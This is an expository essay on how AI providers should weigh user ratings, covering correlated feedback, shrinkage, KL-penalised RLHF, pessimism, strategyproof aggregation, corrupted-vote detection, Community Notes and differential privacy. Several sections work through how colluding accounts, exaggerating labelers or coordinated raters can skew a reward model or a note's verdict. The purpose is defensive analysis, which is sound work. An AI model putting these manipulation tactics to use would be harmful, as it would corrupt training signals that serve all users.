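Ratings from different people can also be correlated, and when they are, limiting each person to one vote does not solve the problem. Suppose 500 users each press thumbs-down once after reading the same angry post, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.1. Treated as one cluster, they have a design effect of 50.9 and an effective sample size of just under 10. The mean should fall to 0.73, but a provider that treated the ratings as independent would put it at 0.13.

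Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own underlying rate. For the five people with 100 clicks each, that model also gives a mean of 0.76, so the approximation is good enough here.

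Clustered standard errors, a more common tool, would fail badly here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for testing language models on groups of related questions. They work as a sliding scale between treating each cluster as one observation and treating every score as independent. But the formula uses the differences between each score and the average, so when all 500 ratings are thumbs-down, the standard error is zero, which would mean that ratings from five people left no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating error ranges on simulated clustered data. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters produced ranges that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

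### One user against the population

The five people may still deserve a different style for themselves. To decide, the provider has to estimate what each one wants, using both that person's few ratings and the average of everyone else's ratings.

Suppose users' feedback can be converted into a score from 0 to 10 for how gentle they want health answers to be. The average of one user's n scores differs from the user's real preference with variance σ²/n, because people are inconsistent. The population average differs from it with variance τ², because people are different. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives the user's own data a weight of

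w = (n/σ²)/(n/σ² + 1/τ²) = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

The population average gets the rest. Pulling an estimate toward the average in this way is called shrinkage.

Suppose the population average is 5, the variance within each user's scores (σ²) is 4, the variance between users' true averages (τ²) is 1, and one user's scores average 9. After one score, the user's data have a weight of 1/5, and the estimate of that user's true average is 5.8. After four scores, the user's data and the population average have equal weight, and the estimate is 7. After 36 scores, it is 8.6. In general, a user's data should outweigh the population average once the number of scores, n, is greater than σ²/τ².

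The threshold depends on what the ratings are about. Two scores are enough to outweigh the average if tastes vary more widely, with a τ² of 4, but it takes more than a hundred if people want nearly the same thing, with a τ² of 0.04. For a factual question such as whether antibiotics cure colds, τ² is zero, so the model should never give a different answer to a user who insists that they do, however many complaints that user sends. The complaints might still be a reason to check the answer for everybody.

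The Beta calculation also follows the shrinkage formula. For a Beta prior, the average noise variance of one rating divided by the variance of the prior equals a + b. Here a + b was 100, so the new ratings had a weight of n/(n + 100).

A high correlation ρ strengthens both the case for personalization and the case against changing the shared model weights. Since σ²/τ² equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, a user's first rating gets a weight of ρ in an estimate of that user's own preference. If ρ is 0.9, the first rating should get 90 percent of the weight when the provider adapts the model to that user. But because the user's ratings are so consistent, the next 99 add almost no evidence about other users.

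For the shared weights, the number of people matters much more than the number of clicks. If k people give m scores each, the average of all their scores estimates the population's preference with variance

τ²/k + σ²/(km)

With five people, 100 scores each and the variances from the example above, this is 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208. Doubling the number of scores per person reduces the total to 0.204, while doubling the number of people reduces it to 0.104.

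### Shrinking steps and constant steps

A live system receives its signals one after another, so it is convenient to write an estimate as a series of small corrections:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (signal − old estimate)

A step size of 1/n for the nth signal gives the ordinary average, which weights every signal equally. A prior worth 100 ratings changes the step to 1/(100 + n). The first thumbs-down then moves the estimate from 0.80 to 0.792, and later ones move it less and less.

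Many systems use a constant step size instead. With a constant step α, the newest signal has a weight of α, and the signal k places before it has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ. At a step of 0.1, the last ten signals together have a weight of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, no matter how many came before them. Five thumbs-down in a row would lower the estimate from 0.80 to 0.47, and twenty would lower it to 0.10. Even if the signals are independent and nothing is changing, the estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average of 19 signals.

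This is a good reason to use 1/n only if users always want the same thing, and their preferences drift. Suppose 80 percent of users accept the blunt style during the first 10,000 ratings, and then the share drops to 40 percent. After another 1,000 ratings, the plain average would still be about 0.76. With a constant step of 0.1, the estimate would on average reach 0.45 within twenty ratings. Providers also cause drift by changing the model, as Cursor does several times a day.

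The best constant step depends on the ratio of drift to noise. Suppose the true preference changes at random between signals with variance q, and each signal measures it with noise of variance r, and let λ = q/r. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, weights each new signal according to how uncertain the current estimate is. Measured in units of r, the uncertainty just after an update equals the step size K itself. Drift then adds λ, so the uncertainty before the next signal is K + λ, and the best weight for that signal is (K + λ)/(K + λ + 1). Once the filter has settled, this weight has to equal K again, so K² + λK − λ = 0 and

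K = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ))/2

If preferences don't drift, λ and K are both 0, the value that a 1/n step approaches as signals accumulate. If drift and noise have equal variance, K is 0.62. When drift is slow, K is close to the square root of λ, so if the drift variance is 100 times smaller, the step should be about 10 times smaller.

A constant step of 0.1 is the best choice when λ is about 0.011. For thumbs ratings with an acceptance rate near 0.80, the noise variance is 0.16, so a step of 0.1 is best only if the rate drifts by about four percentage points between consecutive ratings. That might happen with a single user who rates an answer every few weeks, but it is very unlikely for a product that collects thousands of ratings a day.

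A more realistic drift is one percentage point a day. With 100 ratings a day, λ is then about 0.000006 and the best step is 0.0025. With 10,000 ratings a day, the best step is 0.00025. Each user's signal should therefore have a smaller effect in a busier product, even though the product can follow its users more quickly. The average age of the evidence behind the estimate, weighted by its influence, falls from four days to about ten hours.

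These step sizes apply to an estimate of what users want. The same principle applies to training a neural network, but the numbers can't be used as learning rates, because a learning rate of 0.0025 does not move the model's behavior 0.25% of the way toward the latest signal.

### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Once a provider has an estimate, it must decide how much to change the model's responses. In RLHF, training looks for a model π that maximizes

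average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model and KL is the divergence between the two. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is necessary. If training maximized reward alone, the best possible model would give only the response with the highest reward, over and over. That would be true even if the rewards were perfect.

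With the penalty, the best model has a simple formula. The probability it gives to a response y is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this definition into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

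Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule. The old model is the prior over responses, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated distribution. Training only approximates π*, because a network may be unable to represent it exactly and training may stop before reaching it.

The formula is easiest to use in terms of odds. Suppose the old model gives a gentle answer 1 percent of the time and a blunt one 99 percent of the time, and that the gentle answer's reward is higher by 1. The update multiplies the odds of a gentle answer by exp(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, and the probability of a gentle answer rises to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148, and the probability rises to 60 percent. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.6 percent.

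A small change in β can therefore make the difference between a barely visible update and a nearly total one. The scale of the rewards matters too, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing such settings, so providers have to find workable values by experiment.

### Ten votes or ten thousand

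The formula for π* includes the reward and β but not the number of signals. If the gentle answer has an average advantage of 1, the best model is the same whether that average came from ten votes or ten thousand. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not make the model move less when there is less evidence.

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the prior gradually loses its influence as data arrive. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, study how to update beliefs using a loss function, which measures how badly each possible belief fits an observation. The exponent in their rule contains the sum of the losses over all observations. This sum grows as data arrive, whereas an average reward does not.

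A provider could make the number of votes, n, affect the update again by setting β proportional to 1/n. If β were 10/n, ten votes with an average advantage of 1 would bring the gentle answer to 2.7 percent, and a hundred would bring it to 99.6 percent. But with enough votes, the model would almost never give a blunt answer, even if gentle answers were only slightly better on average. Bissiri and colleagues update a distribution over beliefs, which should narrow as evidence accumulates, whereas a language model is a distribution over responses. The penalty is there partly to keep those responses varied, and they should stay varied even when the data are plentiful.

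*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) supports lowering the penalty β more slowly as the number of comparisons, n, grows. Its bound on how far a trained model falls short of a better one includes a term proportional to β, for staying too close to the old model, and a term proportional to 1/(βn), for trusting an inaccurate reward. Balancing the two makes β proportional to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify a tenth of the penalty. The result assumes the comparisons are independent, so for the five people who clicked 500 times, the provider should use an n closer to 5.5.

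Huang and colleagues derived this for a different penalty, because they consider KL too weak to protect against errors in the reward. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty lets training multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Their method adds a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes making a rare response common much more heavily and lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/β. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the gentle answer would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent instead of 99.6 percent. This would greatly reduce the damage from a mistaken reward, but it would also delay the effect of a correct one.

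A provider can also overcount votes by training on them repeatedly. Suppose it trains at β = 1, makes the result its new reference model, and trains again with the same rewards. Each round treats the votes as new evidence and multiplies the odds of the gentle answer by 2.7. After ten rounds, the gentle answer is at 99.6 percent, the same as if the provider had trained once at β = 0.1. To avoid this, the provider can keep the original reference model or use each vote only once.

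Unanimous votes also cause problems. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, as does DPO, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another follows an S-shaped curve based on the difference between their rewards. The curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so a preference that always goes one way implies an infinite difference in reward. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), citing earlier work, notes that the best model then gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

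A small group can therefore have more influence than a large majority. If 450 of 500 people prefer the gentle answer, the best-fitting difference in reward is log 9, or 2.2. If five out of five prefer it, the best-fitting difference is infinite. In practice, the difference stays finite because training stops, but its size then depends on when. A weak prior of one imaginary vote on each side gives the larger group the larger difference again, with 2.2 for the 500 people and 1.8 for the five.

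In a typical system, 20,000 ratings change a reward model more than twenty do. How much more depends on the rest of the dataset and the learning rate, as well as on how strong the evidence is.

### Marking down uncertain rewards

One fix is for the provider to replace the average estimated reward with a lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range in which the true reward probably lies. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as using an estimate that is below the true value with high probability. Researchers call this approach pessimism.

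The main argument for pessimism is that training selects for the highest score, which is often due to luck. Suppose a provider tries a hundred styles, each acceptable to 80 percent of users, and gets five ratings for each. About 33 of them will receive five thumbs-up out of five. Another style with 4,250 thumbs-up out of 5,000 is almost certainly better than the rest, but its average of 85 percent ranks it below all 33. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves a version of this for a simplified model. A policy based on the best-fitting rewards can fail where a pessimistic one comes close to the best possible result, provided the data cover the good responses.

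Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty for uncertainty from a worst-case argument. They imagine an adversary who may replace the provider's beliefs about the reward with more unfavorable ones but pays a price for departing from them. If the beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the reward to use is

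μ − s²/(2β)

If votes are independent, s² is the variance of a single vote divided by n, so the penalty shrinks as the number of votes grows. The table below applies both repairs to the earlier example. The gentle answer starts at 1 percent and has an average advantage of 1, individual votes have a variance of 4, the blunt answer's reward is known, and β is 0.1.

| Independent votes | Average reward only | 95 percent lower bound | Reward from Hahami and colleagues |
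|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.7% | Near 0% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 12% | 1% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 89% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Under both rules, ten votes are too few to make the gentle answer more common, and ten thousand are enough for nearly the full change. The provider first has to convert correlated votes to an equivalent number of independent ones. If the ten thousand votes came from ten people, with a correlation of 0.9 between votes from the same person, they would count as about eleven independent votes, and the provider should make hardly any change.

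Pessimism does not follow from the Bayesian view of the KL penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that Bayesian averaging over the uncertainty gives μ + s²/(2β), so the less the provider knows about a response, the more training favors it. This happens because the exponential function rises more for an advantage above the mean than it falls for one equally far below. At β = 1, a response whose advantage is equally likely to be 3 or −1 gets an average factor of about 10, while one whose advantage is known to be 1 gets about 2.7. A provider therefore needs another reason for pessimism, usually that it expects training to exploit errors in the reward.

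Choosing the size of an update also requires measuring uncertainty, but ordinary reward models output only a single number. One solution is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71 percent. The models may also share a mistake. If all five learned from the same few enthusiastic users, they could agree closely and still be wrong about everyone else. Training each model on a different set of users would make this dependence on particular users easier to see.

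Pessimism disadvantages small groups. A response that only a few people need will get few ratings, so its cautious reward will stay low even if those people are right about it. If the old model's answer is harmful, caution about the replacement can keep the harmful answer in use. In such cases the provider would do better to seek more evidence, for instance by asking other users or an expert about the new answer, than to wait for it to arrive.

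### What the calculation assumes

All of these results assume that the signals are honest. Given the Beta(80, 20) prior, 500 independent thumbs-down in a row would be almost impossible, so a provider that sees them should suspect coordinated clicks or a new fault before accepting an estimate of 0.13. The formulas also do not protect against users who misreport their preferences to gain more influence.

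The noise level must also be known, and the correlation ρ is hard to estimate from small samples. Among 159 smokers in Littenberg and MacLean's survey, the correlation for cigarettes smoked per day was 0.086, with a 95 percent range from 0 to 0.27. Over that range, the effective sample size for the 500 clicks in the earlier example falls from 500 to about 18.

The prior needs the same scrutiny, because its strength affects how far new ratings move the estimate. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(800, 200) both have a mean of 0.80, but five thumbs-down ratings would lower the first mean to 0.53 and the second to just under 0.80. A hundred ratings of an older model, or from paid annotators who differ from the product's users, should count for less than a hundred ratings from current users. A provider that gives its own tests too much weight will ignore correct complaints.

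Acting on the mean treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but often one is worse. Kaur shows how to allow for this when deciding whether to release a model. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds that it is unsafe must be below 1 to L to justify release. The same reasoning applies to complaints. Suppose the provider would regard the blunt style as a serious problem if fewer than 70 percent of users found it acceptable. Under the original prior, the probability of that is about 1 percent, and it rises to about 7 percent after five independent thumbs-down. If missing the problem would be as bad as an unnecessary review, the provider should do nothing. If missing it would be twenty times as bad, a review is worthwhile at any probability above about 5 percent, so five complaints justify one, even though they lower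 the mean only from 0.80 to 0.76.

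## How much influence rules of aggregation give to one user or a small group

Five independent complaints can justify a review, but to the provider they look much like five complaints from one person with five accounts. Users who know how a provider combines feedback can exaggerate their preferences, rate hundreds of times or recruit friends. The provider often can't tell which users are honest, so it needs to know how much one person could change the model by sending whatever feedback they liked.

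A person's influence is the largest difference that any change in their data could make to the trained model, with everyone else's data held fixed. Effective sample size, by contrast, measures how much information honest signals carry.

If 1,000 users each give one score from 0 to 10 and the provider averages the scores, one user can change the average by at most 10/1,000, or 0.01.

### Means, medians and caps

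Suppose 1,000 accounts score how gentle health answers should be. Honest users own 980 of them, and their scores form a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The other 20 accounts collude to push the estimate up. The table gives the provider's estimate, which should be 5, for three tactics. Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen range, here 3 to 7, with the nearest limit.

| Rule | One score of 10 each | 500 scores of 10 each | One score of 1,000 each |
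|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all scores | 5.10 | 9.55 | 24.90 |
| Clipped mean of all scores | 5.04 | 6.82 | 5.04 |
| Median of all scores | 5.05 | 10 | 5.05 |
| Mean, one score per account | 5.10 | 5.10 | 24.90 |
| Clipped mean, one score per account | 5.04 | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Median, one score per account | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

Unlike ratings on a ten-point scale, many training signals have no natural maximum. One is the gradient, the adjustment to the model's parameters computed from a single example. A provider that uses a mean needs to clip these signals, which limits how extreme each one can be, and to cap how many it counts from each account. Extreme values have little effect on a median, but a provider that uses one still needs the cap, because anyone who sends more than half of the scores controls the result.

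Clipping also reduces the influence of honest users with strong preferences. If 900 users want a gentleness of 4 and 100 users want 10, the mean is 4.6. Clipping at 7 lowers it to 4.3, which halves the effect of the 100. The median is 4, the same as it would be without them.

The median can also be very sensitive to one account when users split into two camps. If 490 honest users want a 2 and 490 want an 8, the usual convention puts the median halfway, at 5. If one more account sends a 10, the median moves to 8, while the mean rises only from 5 to about 5.005.

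Small changes in an estimate can still have a large effect on the model. If the provider uses the average score as a reward and trains with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, raising one answer's reward by 0.1 multiplies that answer's odds by 2.7. Under the plain mean, the 20 accounts can raise the reward that much by giving one score each.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Averaging ratings gives 20 friends the same influence as 20 people with nothing in common. Community Notes, a fact-checking program on the social network X, instead uses a formula that favors support from people who usually disagree. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and the formula determines which ones everybody sees. A provider could score a model's answers in the same way.

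The program began as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. An early version recommended notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, and researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse this. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that Twitter developed instead:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's viewpoint fₙ are positions on a single scale, which the software infers from who agrees with whom.

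The software looks for values that predict the ratings well, but it adds a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ and of each iᵤ and iₙ, and only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by helpfulness.

In a simplified case, μ is 0.3, raters are of average leniency, and a great many people with a viewpoint of 0.8 have all rated a note helpful. The note's helpfulness and viewpoint must account for the remaining 0.7 of each rating. The penalty is smallest with a helpfulness of 0.17 and a note viewpoint of 0.67, which contributes the other 0.53. If helpfulness and viewpoint were penalized equally, the helpfulness would be 0.43. If people with a viewpoint of −0.8 also rate the note helpful, viewpoint can no longer explain the ratings, and the helpfulness rises to 0.7.

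According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's core formula still uses these penalties. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks. The one-sided note above meets neither threshold, but would have met both under equal penalties.

The penalty on helpfulness also holds back notes with few ratings. For a note with k ratings, let r̄ be the average amount by which they exceed what the other terms predict. Laprevotte calculates that

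iₙ = r̄ × k/(k + 8.97),

as if every note started with about nine ratings that show no helpfulness. This is the shrinkage formula from the previous section, with zero in place of the population average. To reach 0.40, a note with 100 ratings needs an r̄ of 0.44, a note with 20 needs 0.58, and a note with five needs 1.12, which is practically out of reach.

Oddly, a supporter can lower a note's helpfulness. A note with twenty ratings and an r̄ of 0.58 just clears the threshold. If another rater likes it only 0.2 more than predicted, its helpfulness falls to 0.394 and it no longer qualifies.

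X also delays every note for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. Since March 2025 that model has taken bursts of ratings into account, which may help against coordinated groups.

There is some evidence that the formula finds notes with broad appeal. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who were not in the program. Democrats rated the notes the formula chose as about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

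Partisans could still game the formula by rating unrelated notes so that they seem to belong to the other side, then supporting a note their own side wants. Laprevotte cites earlier work that found well-placed accounts can fake agreement between sides this way.

### When honesty does not pay

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The mean is not strategyproof. If the average gentleness score is 5 and one of 1,000 users wants a 7, reporting 10 instead of 7 moves the average 0.003 closer to 7. With the median, reporting 10 has the same effect as reporting 7, and reporting less than 5 could only move the result away from 7.

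*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of whether a similar rule is possible for training a model. Its lead author is also the lead author of the work on learning from follow-up messages.

In this setting, k people called labelers each compare n pairs of responses. Every response has known features, such as gentleness or length, and each labeler has a private weight for each feature. The value of a response to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. Labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so they usually pick the response they value more. A dishonest labeler chooses as if they had different weights. The provider wants the model with the highest average value across labelers.

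One of their examples has only two labelers and two answers. The first labeler cares only about gentleness and the second only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on gentleness and 0 on brevity. If both labelers are honest, A wins with an average value of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for B. But the first labeler can pretend to dislike brevity as much as they like gentleness. This cancels the second labeler's weight on brevity, so B wins. The first labeler's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the average falls to 0.375.

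A single liar can do much more damage in a large group. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a method that estimates each labeler's weights and maximizes the average value, with a cautious allowance for error. They prove that, in the worst case, one labeler can reduce the average value from near its maximum to almost nothing by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

In an invented case with 1,000 labelers, all but one want accurate answers and give accuracy a weight of 1. The last labeler gives it a weight of −1, and nobody cares about emojis. An accurate answer without emojis has a total value of 998, and an inaccurate one with an emoji has a total of 0. If the last labeler then acts as if an emoji were worth 1,000, the inaccurate answer wins by 1,000 to 998.

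Such a weight is possible because, under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who always picks the answer with an emoji can appear to have an infinitely strong preference for emojis. If the provider clipped every weight to between −1 and 1, the accurate answer would win easily. But the lie in the two-labeler example involved no weight larger than 1, so clipping would limit the damage, but a labeler could still gain by lying.

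Full strategyproofness severely restricts how a model can be trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by treating each response as a candidate in an election, so that a strategyproof training method becomes a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, such a rule must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

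Both kinds of rule can choose very bad answers. Suppose a rule follows one labeler, who values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other 999 value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, which has an average value of 0.001, although Y's average is nearly 1. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers fails if both are worthless. When values are scaled from 0 to 1, any strategyproof method with k labelers can fall short of the best average by at least (k − 1)/k, leaving it with no more than 1/k of that average. For 1,000 labelers, that is 0.1%, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

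These losses, including the damage from a lie, are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller. If users' preferences for gentleness have a standard deviation of 1 on the ten-point scale, following one randomly chosen user would typically miss the average by about a point. To exploit the method by lying, a labeler must know roughly what others will report and how the provider will use those reports, and few chatbot users know this. The theorems don't estimate how often people lie or how much they gain.

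The impossibility result also assumes that people can have any pattern of preferences. When the choice is along a single scale, such as gentleness, and each person likes points less the farther they are from that person's favorite, the median is strategyproof and usually gives a sensible result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to many features with a method they call the pessimistic median. It estimates each labeler's weights, along with a range of plausible values around them, and takes the median weight for each feature separately. Because the individual weights are uncertain, the medians are too, so the method scores each candidate model by its value under the least favorable plausible medians. The provider chooses the model with the highest score. In the emoji example, the median weight is 0 for emojis and 1 for accuracy, so the accurate answer wins.

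The method is approximately strategyproof, meaning that a labeler can gain only a limited amount by lying. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth. The limit applies to a labeler who lies alone and does not cover 20 accounts that coordinate their reports.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The value of a response must be a sum of contributions from known features. The provider must be able to set each feature independently, which is impossible for features such as thoroughness and brevity. Each labeler's comparisons must also cover every kind of model that a lie might produce, whereas ordinary guarantees require them to cover only the best model.

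The amount of data required is another obstacle. The bound on the method's shortfall has one term that shrinks as labelers are added, because the median settles near the mean, and another that grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of labelers and n is the number of pairs each one compares. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelers would each have to compare a million pairs to bring k/√n down to 1. The bound may be loose, and the method might work with much less data, but most users of a deployed model never rate anything.

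### When part of the data is corrupted

Feedback can also be wrong because of carelessness, software errors or spite. Some theorists therefore assume nothing about motives and suppose that an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the data. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) let the adversary flip votes or alter the features of the responses. Their methods still find a nearly optimal model, though the guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible behaviors.

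No method can undo this kind of corruption completely. Suppose 510 of 1,000 people vote for the gentle answer, and the provider knows that 20 votes are dishonest but not which ones. If all 20 were for the gentle answer, 50 percent of honest users prefer it. If all 20 were against it, 52 percent do. Adding voters wouldn't narrow this two-point gap, even with ten million of them, if the share of dishonest votes stayed the same.

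Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, try to identify the bad votes. They add a correction δ to each comparison in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(the recorded winner wins) = σ(r_winner − r_loser + δ)

Here r is the reward for each response and σ is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. The method assumes that most corrections are zero. If the recorded winner's true reward is 3 lower than the loser's, the vote had a 5 percent chance of occurring. A correction δ of 6 raises this to 95 percent, so one correction can explain the unlikely vote without changing the rewards. Bukharin and colleagues extend the method to DPO.

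The corrupted fraction can refer to people or to comparisons, and the two can differ greatly. In the earlier example, the colluders own 2 percent of the accounts but supply 91 percent of the data when they send 500 scores each. A guarantee against a small fraction of bad comparisons would not protect against them unless the provider first capped how many comparisons each account could contribute.

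Rules that learn whom to trust can collapse when corruption reaches a certain level. Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with the formula's verdicts. In the 2022 version, at least 66 percent of the ratings it checked had to match. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. Some of the raters, acting without coordination, marked down notes they thought were helpful.

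When few raters did this, the filter removed most of them. Once about 12 percent did it consistently, they changed the verdicts the filter used to assess every rater, and it stopped removing them. The simulated program then published only unhelpful notes. Even when every rater was honest, though, it often withheld more than 40 percent of the helpful notes, and nobody knows what share of X's real raters behave this way. The result is therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than that it is near 12 percent.

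A softer alternative is to weight each rater by their record. After accounting for viewpoint, the standard Community Notes formula gives all raters the same influence on a note's helpfulness. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies the helpfulness term by a number for each rater, which is higher if their past ratings followed the notes' estimated helpfulness. On 45 million real ratings, the least influential 1 percent of raters received less than half the standard weight, while the median rater stayed close to it.

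Goyal and colleagues found that trusting the most predictable raters would give the most weight to extreme partisans, because their viewpoint alone predicts their votes.

They then simulated attacks by 100 groups, each with up to 80 raters, who marked down well-rated notes from the other side. The new weights reduced the movement in the targets' scores by 8 to 39 percent, so most of the damage remained.

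### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Computer scientists developed differential privacy to stop published results from revealing personal data. Its definition is also a limit on influence. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's contributions, however many there are. M has user-level differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible models,

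P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S).

A user's data can make any outcome at most exp(ε) times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is 1.105, so an outcome's chance can rise from 1 percent to at most 1.105 percent.

To get this guarantee, the provider limits each user's contribution and then adds noise. In an average of 1,000 capped scores, one user can move the result by at most 0.01, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.01/ε, which is 0.1 here. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is small on a ten-point scale. With only 20 users, the standard deviation would have to be 7, and the average would be useless.

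The guarantee also covers anything the provider later makes from the result without using the ratings again. For example, if a reward model has the guarantee, so does a language model trained on its scores, provided the training doesn't use the users' data in any other way.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Replacing the data of g users one at a time can multiply the probability by up to exp(ε) at each step, so the bound for the group is exp(gε). At ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.7 for 10 colluding users and 7.4 for 20. For 100 users it is about 22,000, which is almost no protection. The version that developers usually apply to large neural networks also lets the probability exceed the bound by a small amount, which grows with the group.

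The definition has to cover everything a user contributes. If it covered only single ratings, a user who sent 500 ratings would count as a group of 500, with a bound of e⁵⁰. The 20 colluders still raise the average by 0.1, because noise makes the final result less certain but does not pull the average back toward the honest value.

### One person with many accounts

All these limits depend on the provider being able to tie accounts to people. Someone with 20 accounts has 20 votes under a cap, and their bound from differential privacy rises from 1.1 to 7.4.

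The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how many honest people have rated the same thing. If n honest scores average 5, m extra accounts that all send a 10 raise the mean by 5m/(n + m). Raising the mean by one point takes 250 accounts if 1,000 honest users have rated the model's style, but only 10 accounts if 40 have. A product with a million users might have only 40 ratings of its answers about a rare disease.

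Providers can make it harder to open accounts whose feedback counts. When Birdwatch began, its volunteers needed a verified phone number from a trusted American carrier, two-factor authentication and a year without a rule violation, according to Wojcik and colleagues. A chatbot company that set the same requirements would lose feedback from people who share a phone or want to stay anonymous.

Another option is to give new accounts little weight until they have a record, but the viewpoint term in Community Notes can have the opposite effect. Goyal and colleagues point out that the penalty on large values pulls a new rater's viewpoint toward zero, so the formula treats that rater as neutral, and neutral raters' ratings affect a note's helpfulness the most. The 2022 version ignored anyone with fewer than ten ratings, which helps, but ten ratings are easy to produce. Longer records are harder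 to fake, but Goyal and colleagues warn that any reputation score gives people a reason to manipulate it. An attacker could rate honestly for months and then use the accumulated weight on the few notes that matter to them.

### Minorities who are right

Rules that limit the influence of small groups also limit it when those groups are right. Suppose 970 of 1,000 users like an answer about a drug, while 30 pharmacists rate it poorly because the dose is wrong. The median rating is positive, and the mean falls only slightly. A method for detecting corrupted votes may treat the pharmacists' ratings as corrupted, since they depart from the general pattern as dishonest ratings would.

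Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings on X and compared the formula's viewpoint scale with data on political positions in 13 countries. The formula selected notes with support from both sides. Because it requires that support, it too rarely attached notes to polarizing posts, especially for recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If a false claim helps one party, that party's supporters can keep a correction from appearing by rating it unhelpful.

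One defense is that showing bad notes is worse than missing good ones. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted that the formula would miss good notes, because bad ones could harm users and the program's reputation. This defense is much less convincing when the model's answers to users already include the wrong dose.

Many notes also fail because they get too few ratings, even without much opposition. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met every requirement of the core formula except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44 percent received no more ratings that counted after the first day. Since late 2025, X has used a second formula that allows notes to be published with fewer ratings.

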